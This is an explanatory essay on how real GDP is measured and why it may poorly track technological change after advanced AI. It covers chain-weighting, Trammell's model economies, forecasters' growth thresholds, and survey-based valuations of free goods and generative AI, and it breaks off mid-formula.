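# Measuring the Pace of Technological Change: Economic Indicators Beyond Real GDP

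## What does real GDP growth measure, and why do AI forecasters use it?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. It is the sum of household consumption, business investment, government purchases, and exports minus imports. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and its growth rate is the most widely used single gauge of economic progress. Economists use it to judge how fast living standards are rising and to derive their standard measures of technological progress. People who forecast advanced AI often express the effect of a future system as a growth rate of world output. How well real GDP growth suits these purposes depends on how statisticians compute it.

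### From spending to quantities

Nominal GDP, which official US releases call current-dollar GDP, adds up spending at current prices. It rises when people buy more and when the same things cost more. In the second quarter of 2026, US nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% and real GDP at only 1.5%, according to the August estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which compiles the US national accounts. Most of the increase in nominal GDP therefore came from higher prices.

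In the national income and product accounts (NIPA), the Bureau removes price changes by dividing spending on each category of goods by a price index for that category, as *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan, 2000) explains. If spending on shoes rises 5% and shoe prices rise 3%, the quantity of shoes has risen about 2%. The Bureau also adjusts for quality at this step. When this year's computer costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast, it records a fall in the price of computing, and therefore a larger quantity of computing.

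A change in a price index can change real growth even if people make and buy exactly the same things. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) first reported US growth of 3.4% for that quarter, and a month later the Bureau raised the figure to 4.3%. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of revised software prices, according to the Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

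That leaves the harder job of combining shoes, software and haircuts into one growth rate. The rule is to weight each good's growth by its spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it:

g = Σ sᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of the quantity of good i, sᵢ is its share of spending, and the shares sum to one. Even rapid growth in a good therefore adds little to total growth if people spend little on it. Suppose people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on computing, and food output grows 1% while computing output grows 30%. Total growth is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. If computing took only 2% of spending, total growth would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%.

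### Why statisticians chain the years

Spending shares and prices change over time, so someone has to choose which year's to use. Until 1996 the Bureau valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The flaw in this method is that the growth rate depends on the base year. Whelan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, calculated US growth in 1998 using prices from different years. Growth was 4.5% with 1995 prices, 6.5% with 1990 prices, 18.8% with 1980 prices, and 37.4% with 1970 prices.

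Computers account for much of this. From the mid-1980s the Bureau adjusted computer prices for quality, and the measured price of computing power fell sharply. At 1970 prices, the computers of 1998 would have been worth so much that their growth outweighed everything else. More generally, people buy more of whatever gets cheaper, so the fastest-growing goods are usually those whose old prices overstate their present worth. Economists call the resulting error substitution bias. The Bureau moved the base year forward every five years, which made recent figures more accurate but older ones less so. Whelan also objected, more fundamentally, that there is no good reason to care what output would have been worth at the prices of one arbitrary year.

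The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) considers an economy that makes only computers and oranges. Computer output grows 10% a year and orange output stays constant. If each good starts with half of all spending, growth measured at first-year prices is 5% in the first year. Computers are still valued at their old price in later years, so they make up a growing share of measured output. Measured growth therefore rises to 8.7% after twenty years and continues towards 10%, even though neither good's output is growing any faster than before.

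Chain-weighting removes this drift. Statisticians compute each period's growth using that period's own spending shares, then link the periods into a series. Computer prices fall about as fast as the number of computers rises, so computers' share of spending stays at half, and the San Francisco Fed gives a steady growth rate of 5%. In practice, the Bureau calculates each year's growth twice, once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, and takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors. Irving Fisher popularised this formula in 1922. For computers and oranges, the two calculations give 5.0% and 4.8%, and the mean is 4.9%.

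Chain-weighting makes the level of real GDP harder to interpret. A fixed-price total is a year's output valued at the base year's prices. The level of chain-weighted real GDP is only the running product of past growth rates, and its parts do not sum to the whole. Whelan shows how easily this misleads. Subtracting real computer output from US real GDP is invalid and understates growth in the rest of the economy. It lowers apparent growth in 1996–98 from 3.8% a year to 2.1%, as if computers had produced nearly half the growth.

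Real GDP is path-dependent. Because each year's shares affect its level, two routes to the same final state can, in principle, end with different values.

### Productivity

The usual measures of technological progress start from the same output figures. Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an index of real output divided by a combined index of labour and capital, with each input weighted by its share of costs. TFP growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain.

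According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, which leaves total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.8% after rounding. Labour productivity grew 2.2%, of which the Bureau attributes 0.9 percentage points to more capital per hour worked, 0.4 to a change in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to TFP.

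TFP is the closest thing to an official measure of the pace of technological change, but it is a residual. By the agency's own account, it also captures economies of scale, better use of existing methods and the movement of resources between firms. The output in its numerator is a chain-weighted index built from GDP, excluding government, non-profit institutions and households. Trammell (2026) concludes in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that any problem with share-weighted growth carries over to every productivity figure computed from it.

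### When the number behaves well

Share-weighted growth works as well as one could ask when everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor people divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. For example, a person with ten times the income buys ten times as much of everything.

Formally, tastes are homothetic when a utility function U (a score that ranks baskets of goods) can represent them and doubles whenever every quantity in the basket doubles. If U rises 5%, the new basket is exactly as good as the old one with 5% more of everything, though people don't necessarily feel 5% happier.

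In the example of computers and oranges, if everyone scores a basket by multiplying the number of computers by the number of oranges and taking the square root, they will spend half of any budget on each good, however rich they are. Ten per cent more computers then multiplies the score by the square root of 1.1, a rise of 4.9%. Fisher's formula gave the same figure from prices and quantities alone, so statisticians can use it here to measure the change in wellbeing without asking people how they feel.

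This works because of how people shop. They buy each good up to the point where the last dollar brings the same benefit wherever they spend it, so relative prices reveal relative benefits. If Uᵢ is the benefit of one more unit of good i and xᵢ is its quantity, the good's spending share equals Uᵢxᵢ/U. (A theorem of Euler's guarantees, for a score of this kind, that the terms Uᵢxᵢ add up to exactly U.) Put those shares into the growth formula:

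g = Σ sᵢ gᵢ = Σ Uᵢ xᵢ gᵢ / U = growth rate of U

The right-hand side is what people gain from having more of each good, as a proportion of their starting score. Real growth equals growth in wellbeing in this restricted sense.

Path-dependence disappears as well. The score depends only on what is in the basket now, not on whether the computers or the oranges came first. Without the condition, the order can matter. Suppose two goods each start with half of spending and each grow 10%, one after the other. Growth in the first good raises the second good's share to 60%, while growth in the second leaves the shares unchanged. If the first good grows first, the total rises by 5% and then 6%, or 11.3% altogether. In the other order, it rises by 5% twice, or 10.3%, even though the final basket is the same.

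Real tastes do not meet the condition. A starving person spends nearly all their money on basic calories, while a billionaire spends a tiny share. Trammell therefore treats this as a different kind of problem from gaps in the data, since better surveys cannot solve it because no common score exists. How much the problem matters in practice is a separate question. Its main source is probably new goods, which can slow GDP growth even as they make people better off.

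### How AI forecasting came to rest on GDP

The practice of describing advanced AI by its effect on growth goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises his 2001 model, in which output grows at 4.3% a year until machines can do most jobs, and at about 40% a year afterwards.

Later forecasters used growth rates to define takeoff speed, which is how gradually or abruptly powerful AI arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come close to.

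Transformative AI generally means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of AI timelines became a standard reference, defined it as software that would cause a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. Software could therefore meet her definition before any statistical agency recorded a change in growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the decisive events may come before growth changes at all.

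The third benchmark is the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Tom Davidson used it in a 2021 study, where he tentatively put a 30% probability on such growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu made the definition more precise by requiring annual world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a quick rebound from a crash doesn't count. They also specify output as competent statistical agencies would measure it, including new products, so their threshold, unlike Cotra's, depends on the official figures.

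A definition of transformative AI need not include a growth rate. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. Machines can then build more machines, and a shortage of workers no longer holds output back. Under this definition, rapid growth is a prediction about transformative AI that could turn out false.

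Forecasters adopted growth-based definitions for understandable reasons. Estimates of world output go back thousands of years, so David Roodman could fit a model to all of recorded economic history. Its median projection has output reaching infinity in 2047, a sign that the trend must break at some point. Growth theorists also make predictions about output, and forecasters can use official GDP figures to settle bets. GDP also lets people who agree on little else compare their forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years with forecasts of growth above 30% a year. GDP also has a respectable record. Even Trammell, who thinks it is a poor guide for choosing between possible futures, grants that in any given year the countries with high GDP are nearly always the better ones to live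 in.

Growth compounds, so the thresholds are easier to understand as doubling times. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years (now = 1) | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | Usual pace of growth per person in rich countries |
| 19% | 4 years | 5.7 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
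| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | Explosive growth, in Davidson and in Erdil and Besiroglu |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | Christiano's one-year doubling |

A forecaster who predicts 30% growth could be expecting any of four changes. The first is a larger economy, which can double in size because the population doubles, even if nobody is better off and nothing is invented. The second is greater wellbeing, which a cheap vaccine can raise enormously while adding almost nothing to spending. The third is more advanced technology, including things that people know how to make but that hardly anyone buys yet or that the law forbids. The fourth is faster change as felt by the people living through it, which can be very fast during a war or an epidemic, even in a year when output falls.

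## Can technology race ahead while real GDP growth stays flat?

Real GDP growth can, in principle, stay flat or even fall while producers get better at making everything. This can happen if people, as they get richer, shift their spending towards goods whose output grows slowly. Trammell has proved that this is possible by working out several small model economies in which it happens. It is much less clear how likely it is after advanced AI, and Trammell's own estimates span a huge range.

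### Food and string quartets

In the simplest model, an economy at first makes only food. Food output grows 5% a year, so real GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once performances are common, their number grows 1% a year, while food output keeps growing 5%.

Real GDP growth is now a weighted average of 5% and 1%. If quartets take a share s of spending, growth is

g = (1 − s) × 5% + s × 1%

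Growth is 4.2% when quartets make up 20% of spending, 3% at 50%, and 1.8% at 80%. In this model, quartets' share of spending keeps rising towards 100%, so growth falls towards 1%. The first performances don't cause a jump in growth that offsets this. Their number grows extremely fast at first because it starts from zero, but their share of spending also starts from zero.

The share rises because there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a single good. Trammell gives each good the wellbeing function

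u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), with θ > 1

Here c is the quantity consumed, ū is the ceiling, and c̄ is a constant chosen so that u is zero when nothing is consumed. The second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so u approaches ū without reaching it. Total wellbeing is the sum of u over the two goods. Because food output grows quickly, people soon get close to the ceiling for food, where another meal adds very little wellbeing. The relative price of food then falls faster than its relative quantity rises, so spending shifts to quartets. If θ is 2 and quantities are large, food spending falls by about 4% a year relative to quartet spending. At that rate, the quartets' share of spending takes about 35 years to go from 50% to 80%.

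People eat as much as they would have without the quartets, and they have music too. But Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads* that real GDP eventually becomes far higher in the world where nobody invents the quartet, and the gap grows without limit. To justify the ceiling, they cite Nathan Rothschild, who had an enormous fortune and died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then would not have helped him, but a new good, the antibiotic, would have.

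Measured real GDP growth also depends on the order of events. Suppose two countries start with the same food output, growing 5% a year. The first never has string quartets. The second has them for fifty years, during which its real GDP grows 3% a year on average, and then loses the ability to play them. Over the fifty years real GDP rises 11.5-fold in the first country and 4.4-fold in the second, and the loss of the quartets can only lower the second figure. The two countries now have the same food and nothing else, yet their real GDP differs by a factor of more than two. Economists who study index numbers have understood this kind of path-dependence since the 1970s, but Trammell thinks most other economists have forgotten it.

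In this model statisticians could record every price and quantity perfectly and would still report the slowdown.

### An automated economy that grows 1.5% a year

In 2025 Trammell published a starker example, in which growth ends up slower after full automation than before it. At first there is one good, whose output grows 2% a year. People score their consumption as

U = ln x₁ + x₂

where x₁ is the quantity of the old good and x₂ the quantity of a new good that nobody can make yet. Each doubling of the old good adds the same amount to the score, so extra units matter less and less. Each unit of the new good adds one point, however many people already have.

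When output of the old good reaches one unit per person, a technological advance automates all production and makes the new good possible. The two goods cost the same. For the next 14 years, productivity in both grows 30% a year, continuously compounded, so the economy's capacity rises by a factor of e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67. People keep buying one unit of the old good, because a second unit would add less to their score than a unit of the new one, so all the extra capacity goes into the new good. After 14 years, each person buys one unit of the old good and about 66 of the new, and the old good accounts for about 1/67 of spending. Real GDP grows 30% a year throughout.

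Now suppose that productivity in the new good stops improving, while productivity in the old good grows 100% a year. Whenever the quantity of the old good doubles, its price halves, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Real GDP growth is therefore

g = (1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5%

Growth was 2% before automation. If nobody had invented the new good, growth would have risen to 30% and then to 100%, but people would have been much worse off. Their score at the end of the 14 years would have been 4.2 instead of about 66.

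The numbers in this example depend on unusual tastes, since hardly anything stays equally valuable however much of it people have. The old good always contributes 1/67 of its growth rate to GDP growth, so if that rate kept rising, GDP growth would eventually rise too. But if wellbeing from the old good has a ceiling, as it does for food in the first model, the good's share of spending can shrink faster than its growth rate rises, and GDP growth need not rise.

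### When every good ends up free

In Trammell's most extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and available in unlimited quantities, yet real GDP growth never changes.

The model has a good for every point in time, numbered by the date at which it becomes free, so good 10 becomes free at date 10. Before then, one unit of a good costs i, the time left until it becomes free. As with food, there is a limit to what each good can add to wellbeing. A quantity x of any good adds 1 − e^(−x), which approaches 1 as x grows but never exceeds it.

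Everyone has a fixed budget of ¼. They take unlimited amounts of whatever is already free and spend their money on goods that are not free yet. The best way to spend it is to buy

x = −ln i

units of each good with i between 0 and 1, and none of the goods that are further off and still too expensive. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, or −i ln i. As a share of the budget that is −4i ln i. Each good moves closer to its free date as time passes, so its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i ln i). Multiply the share by the growth rate and everything cancels except the 4.

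| Time until free (i) | Quantity bought | Growth rate of quantity | Weight in spending | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 4 |

(The weights are densities, because the goods form a continuous line. They average to 1 over all the goods that people pay for.)

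Goods that have only just become affordable and goods that are nearly free both grow very fast, but people spend little on them. Most spending goes to goods in between, which grow more slowly. As time passes, new goods become affordable and old ones become nearly free, so the pattern of spending is the same at every date. Real GDP growth is therefore constant, at 400% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, and if it is 200 years, growth is 2% a year.

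Trammell compares this to books. Anyone with a browser can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so the supply of that book has in effect already exploded. People spend the savings on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies of the old one.

Something like this may explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady through such different technologies. Trammell tentatively suggests that world output once grew mainly because there were more people, and that it now grows mainly because each person buys new kinds of things. The second part fits James Bessen's finding that several important categories of goods first gained a larger share of spending as they became abundant, then lost it as people had enough. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, independently reaches a similar explanation. Most growth theories need the quantity,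 quality or variety of goods to rise exponentially, which usually works only if spillovers between producers have exactly the right strength. In Horii's theory, a constant number of new goods arrives each year, and steady measured growth comes from how their prices and quantities change afterwards. These models show that steady growth need not mean steady technological progress, but they do not establish that history worked this way.

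### Why GDP still tracks prosperity

Trammell shows that real GDP could have its good record across countries and decades even in a world where relying on it would lead to exactly the wrong decisions about the future.

Suppose goods are invented in a fixed order and the nth good grows 5/n% a year, so food grows 5%, string quartets 2.5% and haircuts 1.67%. The only uncertainty is how many goods people will invent. Spending shifts towards the slowest-growing good, so long-run growth is 5% if invention stops at food, 1% if it reaches the fifth good and 0.5% if it reaches the tenth. Every invention makes people better off but lowers real GDP, so the future with the highest GDP is the one in which people are worst off.

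An economist living in any of these worlds would still find that GDP works well:

- At a given date all countries have the same goods available, and those with higher GDP can afford more of them.
- From year to year, GDP falls when a recession or a bad harvest cuts the output of everything, and people are worse off.
- Over a century the quantities of old goods grow and new goods arrive, so GDP and prosperity both rise.

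All of these comparisons are within a single history of technology, so they provide no evidence about how that history compares with one in which people invented different things. A forecaster needs that comparison to predict what AI will do. Trammell goes further and thinks that, given two random possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly. That judgement depends on how likely different futures are, and Trammell doesn't try to specify those probabilities.

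The example assumes that later goods grow more slowly, which is not generally true. Semiconductors are much newer than concerts, and their output has grown much faster. Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might still slow growth. First, more goods spread researchers more thinly. If n goods each get 1/n of the researchers, and there are no spillovers between them, productivity in each grows only 1/n as fast as it would with all the researchers. Some standard growth models use this mechanism to explain why a large increase in the number of researchers has not sped up growth. Second, producers learn by doing, and they make few units of a good while it is new and expensive, so at first its output may grow more slowly than that of an established good. Both effects are plausible, but we can't tell from these arguments how large the drag would be.

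### Goods whose prices collapse

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, had already made a related argument that many people in AI forecasting know. US real GDP is about six times what it was in 1960. Wentworth finds this increase far too small, because in 1960 a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have supplied it.

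Wentworth's explanation uses an economy that makes only apples and brass. In the first year, people buy three units of each at $1 a unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and they buy 15 units. The price and quantity of apples stay the same. At the first year's prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the second year's prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of only 1.36. The further the price of brass falls, the less brass counts in output measured at recent prices. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. He therefore thinks the smoothness of past GDP growth is little evidence that powerful AI will arrive smoothly.

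Wentworth acknowledges that US statisticians no longer use a single recent year's prices. With Fisher's formula, real GDP in the apples and brass example grows by a factor of 2.02. Wentworth thinks the long-run conclusion still roughly holds under chain-weighting, because a good still loses its weight within a few years of its price collapsing.

That is true only if people spend less on the good as it gets cheaper. For example, if the price of brass falls tenfold and people buy five times as much, its share of spending drops from a half to a third. In the earlier example of computers and oranges, computers kept half of all spending, so real GDP reflected their growth in full. The result therefore depends on how much more of a good people want once it is cheap, which is a matter of taste. Even a large fall in cost may not matter much. One reader of the essay objected that nobody today can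 buy wine made in 2058 at any price, and that it will be cheap in 2058, but this will not be a revolution.

Measuring real GDP at the prices of an early base year gives revolutionised goods a large weight. Wentworth suggests that GDP at 1960 prices is a reasonable guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. But those prices reflect how valuable a good was when it was scarce, so they can make a trivial change look enormous. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At today's price for juice, real GDP would rise by a factor of millions, but in practice people near a beach would have free orange juice. The results also depend heavily on the year chosen, as Whelan's figures for 1998 showed, and there are no 1960 prices for goods invented later, such as smartphones.

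### Is this just Baumol's cost disease?

William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes as it ever did, while factories need ever fewer hours of work for each product. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, the slow-growing sector takes up a growing share of spending and pulls down growth in the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Trammell and Jones use the name for their own version of the food and quartets model, in which workers move between the two industries.

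A commenter on Trammell's 2025 example argued that the new good need not be a new invention. Growth would slow in the same way if people could always have made the good but did not want it until they had enough of the old one. On this view, the result comes entirely from people's tastes and has little to do with automation.

Trammell agreed that the mechanism is the same, but thought it changed the debate about AI. Economists usually cite Baumol to argue that AI will leave some goods that only humans can make, which will hold back growth. The usual reply is that truly general AI and robotics would leave no such goods. Trammell's example shows that growth can slow even then, because the technology that automates the old goods may also bring new ones whose output grows slowly.

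The commenter had a stronger point about how likely this is. If tastes cause the slowdown, there is no special reason to expect AI to trigger it, and past increases in productivity should be a decent guide to future ones. Trammell accepted this for the case where AI only moves the economy faster along its existing path. But full automation would probably also change the direction of technology, and at 30% growth the economy would be hundreds of times larger within 25 years. People would be choosing among goods at levels of wealth nobody has experienced, and their spending could shift at any point along the way. The commenter replied that, given enough time, humans could make at least a little of almost anything that an automated economy could, and struggled to think of an exception.

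Trammell said that the example was only meant to show a possibility. He would be surprised if the effect on its own outweighed the boost from automation, and new goods whose output grew unusually fast would add to growth instead. That reading of the 2025 example seems right. Many forecasters had assumed that slow GDP growth after full automation was a contradiction, and the example shows that it is not, but gives little reason to expect it.

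### Robots that build robots

The strongest case for fast growth starts from machines that can make everything, including more of themselves. Suppose there are K robots, and each can build A robots a year or produce other goods of the same value. Total output is AK. If people save and invest a fraction s of it, the number of new robots each year is sAK, and the stock grows at the rate

sAK / K = sA

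If each robot can build two robots a year and people invest half of output, the economy grows 100% a year without any further invention. Better robots can build more robots a year, so growth speeds up until they reach the highest rate at which a machine can copy itself.

To get a sense of how high that could be, Trammell looks at animals. An octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. Trammell treats this as a lower limit for machines, since evolution probably did not find the fastest possible method, and since a robot economy could divide the work among specialised factories while each octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself. If people invested a fifth of output, the formula would give growth of 50,000-fold a year, more than a million times today's rate. (Energy and raw materials might run out well before that.)

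A simpler argument is that if robots can do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could carry out the next thousand years of economic history in ten. Trammell finds both arguments powerful but sees gaps in them. Some kinds of research may have to proceed one step at a time, however many machines are available. The robots might also introduce new goods even faster than they speed up research as a whole, which could bring more prosperity but slower measured growth. And the formula sA applies to real GDP only if tastes are homothetic. Otherwise, spending could move to goods made by machines that reproduce more slowly or more quickly.

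Erdil and Besiroglu take up two objections that come close to Trammell's. The first is that the economy might grow explosively without the official statistics showing it. They consider this unlikely because revisions to US GDP have shown no consistent bias in the early estimates, and because statistical agencies would probably get more money and better tools as the economy grew. This is a good answer to the worry about measurement error, but it doesn't address Trammell's argument, in which the statisticians make no errors.

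The second objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as therapy or chess tournaments. Suppose that only humans can supply a fraction f of goods, and that AI makes all the others unlimited. If people can move freely into the remaining human jobs, output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how poorly goods replace one another. With f at 10% and ρ at −2, a pessimistic value, output still rises 32-fold. With values that Erdil and Besiroglu find more realistic, it rises between a thousand and ten thousand times, enough for an extended period of explosive growth.

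This is persuasive about human-made goods, but the calculation assumes that everyone has the same homothetic tastes over a fixed set of goods, which rules out the decoupling that Trammell describes. The same gap limits what we can learn from Epoch AI's GATE model, a simulation of AI automation and investment. GATE does include Baumol effects, but they are weak. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it still reaches 12% at 40% of tasks when extra obstacles are added. These effects come from tasks that AI cannot yet do, whereas the effects Trammell describes can persist after AI can do every task. GATE's speed is also hard to take literally, since its default run has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which its developers consider extremely unlikely.

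Trammell gives about a one in three chance that a good in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. Candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and the human touch. Many of these would hold back only the GDP figure. If governments banned people from renting out beaches and artefacts, spending would go elsewhere and real GDP could explode again, even though the ban would make everyone worse off.

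In the remaining two-thirds of cases, Trammell's central guess is the one the octopus suggests, with growth peaking one million to ten million times higher than today. The uncertainty around it is enormous. There is a one in four chance that the peak is less than ten times today's rate, and a one in four chance that it is more than a trillion times. Adding the cases together gives

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

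So Trammell puts even odds on real GDP growth ever exceeding ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider explosive growth about as likely as not this century if AI that can do most or all human work arrives. In most of their slow-growth cases, something such as regulation, a shortage of resources or slow automation keeps AI from transforming production. Trammell's slow-growth cases, by contrast, include worlds where robots have already multiplied the output of everything people buy today, and people have moved on to buying something else.

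## Can GDP be repaired by counting what it leaves out?

GDP counts what people pay for, so it leaves out many things that make them better off, such as free software, home cooking, leisure and longer lives. It also depends on statisticians noticing when a product improves, which is hard for something that improves as fast as AI. Economists have proposed corrections for all of these. The corrections work fairly well for the particular omissions, but they don't solve the problem Trammell describes, because they still add different goods into a single total.

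### Asking people what free goods are worth

Wikipedia, search engines and the free version of ChatGPT have a price of zero, so using them adds nothing to household consumption in the national accounts. GDP can even fall when people become better off. Suppose people buy a phone and a digital camera, and later replace both with a smartphone that costs the same as the old phone. They save the price of the camera, but measured output falls by that amount unless statisticians record that the phone has improved.

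In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose adding the missing benefits (the "B") to GDP. They run experiments to find the smallest payment people would accept to give up a good for a month (their "willingness to accept"). For a free good, this payment measures consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for a good and what they do pay.

The 2023 manuscript of *GDP-B* reports a test with 2,885 American Facebook users. Each person made one choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum the researchers picked at random from twelve amounts between $1 and $1,000. To encourage honest answers, they carried out one choice in every 200 and checked remotely that people who took the money stayed off the site. They estimated that half of users would give up Facebook for about $42 a month, or $506 a year. More than a fifth would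 not give it up even for $1,000 a month.

The simpler of their two ways to turn this into a growth rate is to add the value of free goods to income:

GDP-B growth factor = (T₁ / T₀) / P

Here T is nominal GDP plus the total amount people would have to be paid to give up the free good, and P is the factor by which prices have risen. The US had 202 million Facebook users in 2017, so Facebook adds $506 × 202 million, or $102 billion, to that year's nominal GDP of $19.39 trillion. It adds nothing to the 2003 figure because it had not yet launched. Real growth over the 14 years becomes 29.5% instead of 28.8%, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points a year.

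The other method treats the arrival of a new good as a fall in price from the reservation price, the level at which nobody would use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate this level at $2,152 a year for Facebook, which adds 1.5 percentage points to growth over 14 years, or 0.11 a year. Nobody can observe a reservation price, and the result depends heavily on it. A cautious estimate of $780 adds only 0.3 points over the same period, and a high one of $8,126 adds nearly 7.

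GDP already includes some free services through the advertising that pays for them, which is one objection to counting them separately. But Wikipedia carries no advertising, and where there is advertising, advertisers are paying for people's attention, so the amount they pay is a poor measure of how much people benefit. A stronger objection is that the experiment measures what one person loses by leaving Facebook while everyone else stays. People might lose much less if all their friends left too.

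### What is generative AI worth to its users?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. They asked American users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500. In July 2025 the average user wanted $98. By March 2026 this had risen to $124.50, and the number of users had grown to 115.3 million. The total consumer surplus in March was therefore

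$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

This was up from $116 billion in July 2025. The newest estimate is $183 billion for July 2026, from Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the figure. Average valuations fell slightly after March, so the growth since then has come from new users. For comparison, AI companies' worldwide revenue from consumers was about $14 billion in 2025.

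These totals depend on a minority of users who say they value AI very highly. In March the median user wanted only about $11 a month to give up AI, while 12% refused $500. For Facebook, the researchers used the median so that extreme answers would not dominate. If they had done the same for AI, the March total would have been about $16 billion. The average is the right basis for a total, since a few people may get most of the benefit, but it is harder to measure. It would be higher without the $500 cap, and the answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to give up AI or received the money.

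Almost half of the users in the March survey used AI for work, so GDP may already include some of the benefit through what they produce. Even at face value, the $67 billion rise between July 2025 and July 2026 is only about 0.2% of US GDP, so adding it would make measured growth slightly faster but not explosive.

### Making better use of the same goods

A restaurant meal adds its full price to GDP, but the same meal cooked at home adds only the price of the ingredients. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, propose a measure called expanded GDP that would include the kind of value a home cook adds. They build on the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in 1966 that people don't get wellbeing directly from the goods they buy. Instead, they turn those goods into something they value, as a cook uses a recipe to turn ingredients into dinner. Lancaster called the way they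 do this a consumption technology, and a better one, such as a better recipe, produces something people value more from the same goods.

The idea therefore covers more than household work. If free reviews online help someone find a better hotel for the same price, that is also an improvement in consumption technology. If θ is the proportional improvement, then

expanded GDP = (1 + θ) × GDP

The extra amount, θ × GDP, is what people would be willing to pay for the improvement. If GDP is $100 and θ is 5%, expanded GDP is $105. Alternatively, people could keep their old level of wellbeing while spending only about $95. Hulten and Nakamura's earlier *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (2017) calls this output-saving technical change. Unlike ordinary technical change, which saves labour and capital in making goods, it reduces the amount of goods people need for the same wellbeing,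 so it can lower GDP without making people worse off.

θ is very hard to measure. Researchers can ask what people would accept to give up Facebook and what they would accept to give up Instagram, but adding the two answers understates the loss of both, because someone who loses only one can switch to the other. In the Facebook experiment, people who also used Instagram did value Facebook less. Such studies also appear only occasionally, whereas national accounts require consistent figures on a regular schedule. Hulten and Nakamura therefore see expanded GDP as a work in progress, best kept in an experimental account alongside the official one.

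### Leisure, inequality and length of life

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, go further and combine consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy in one number. They imagine someone about to live a whole life as a random person in some country, without knowing how rich they will be, how hard they will work or how long they will live. They then calculate the factor, λ, by which we would have to multiply everyone's consumption in the United States to make a random life there as attractive as one in, say, France. If λ is 0.9, the French are as well off as Americans would be with 10% less consumption.

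To answer this, Jones and Klenow give each year of life a score:

u = ū + log C + v(ℓ)

Here ū is a constant that sets the value of being alive, C is consumption and v(ℓ) is the benefit of leisure. The logarithm means that a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone, so an extra dollar is worth more to the poor. If we leave out economic growth and the discounting of later years, a lifetime is worth its average yearly score multiplied by life expectancy, e. This leads to the formula

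log λ = [(e − e₀) / e₀] × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²) + (log c − log c₀) + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ₀)) − ½(σ² − σ₀²)

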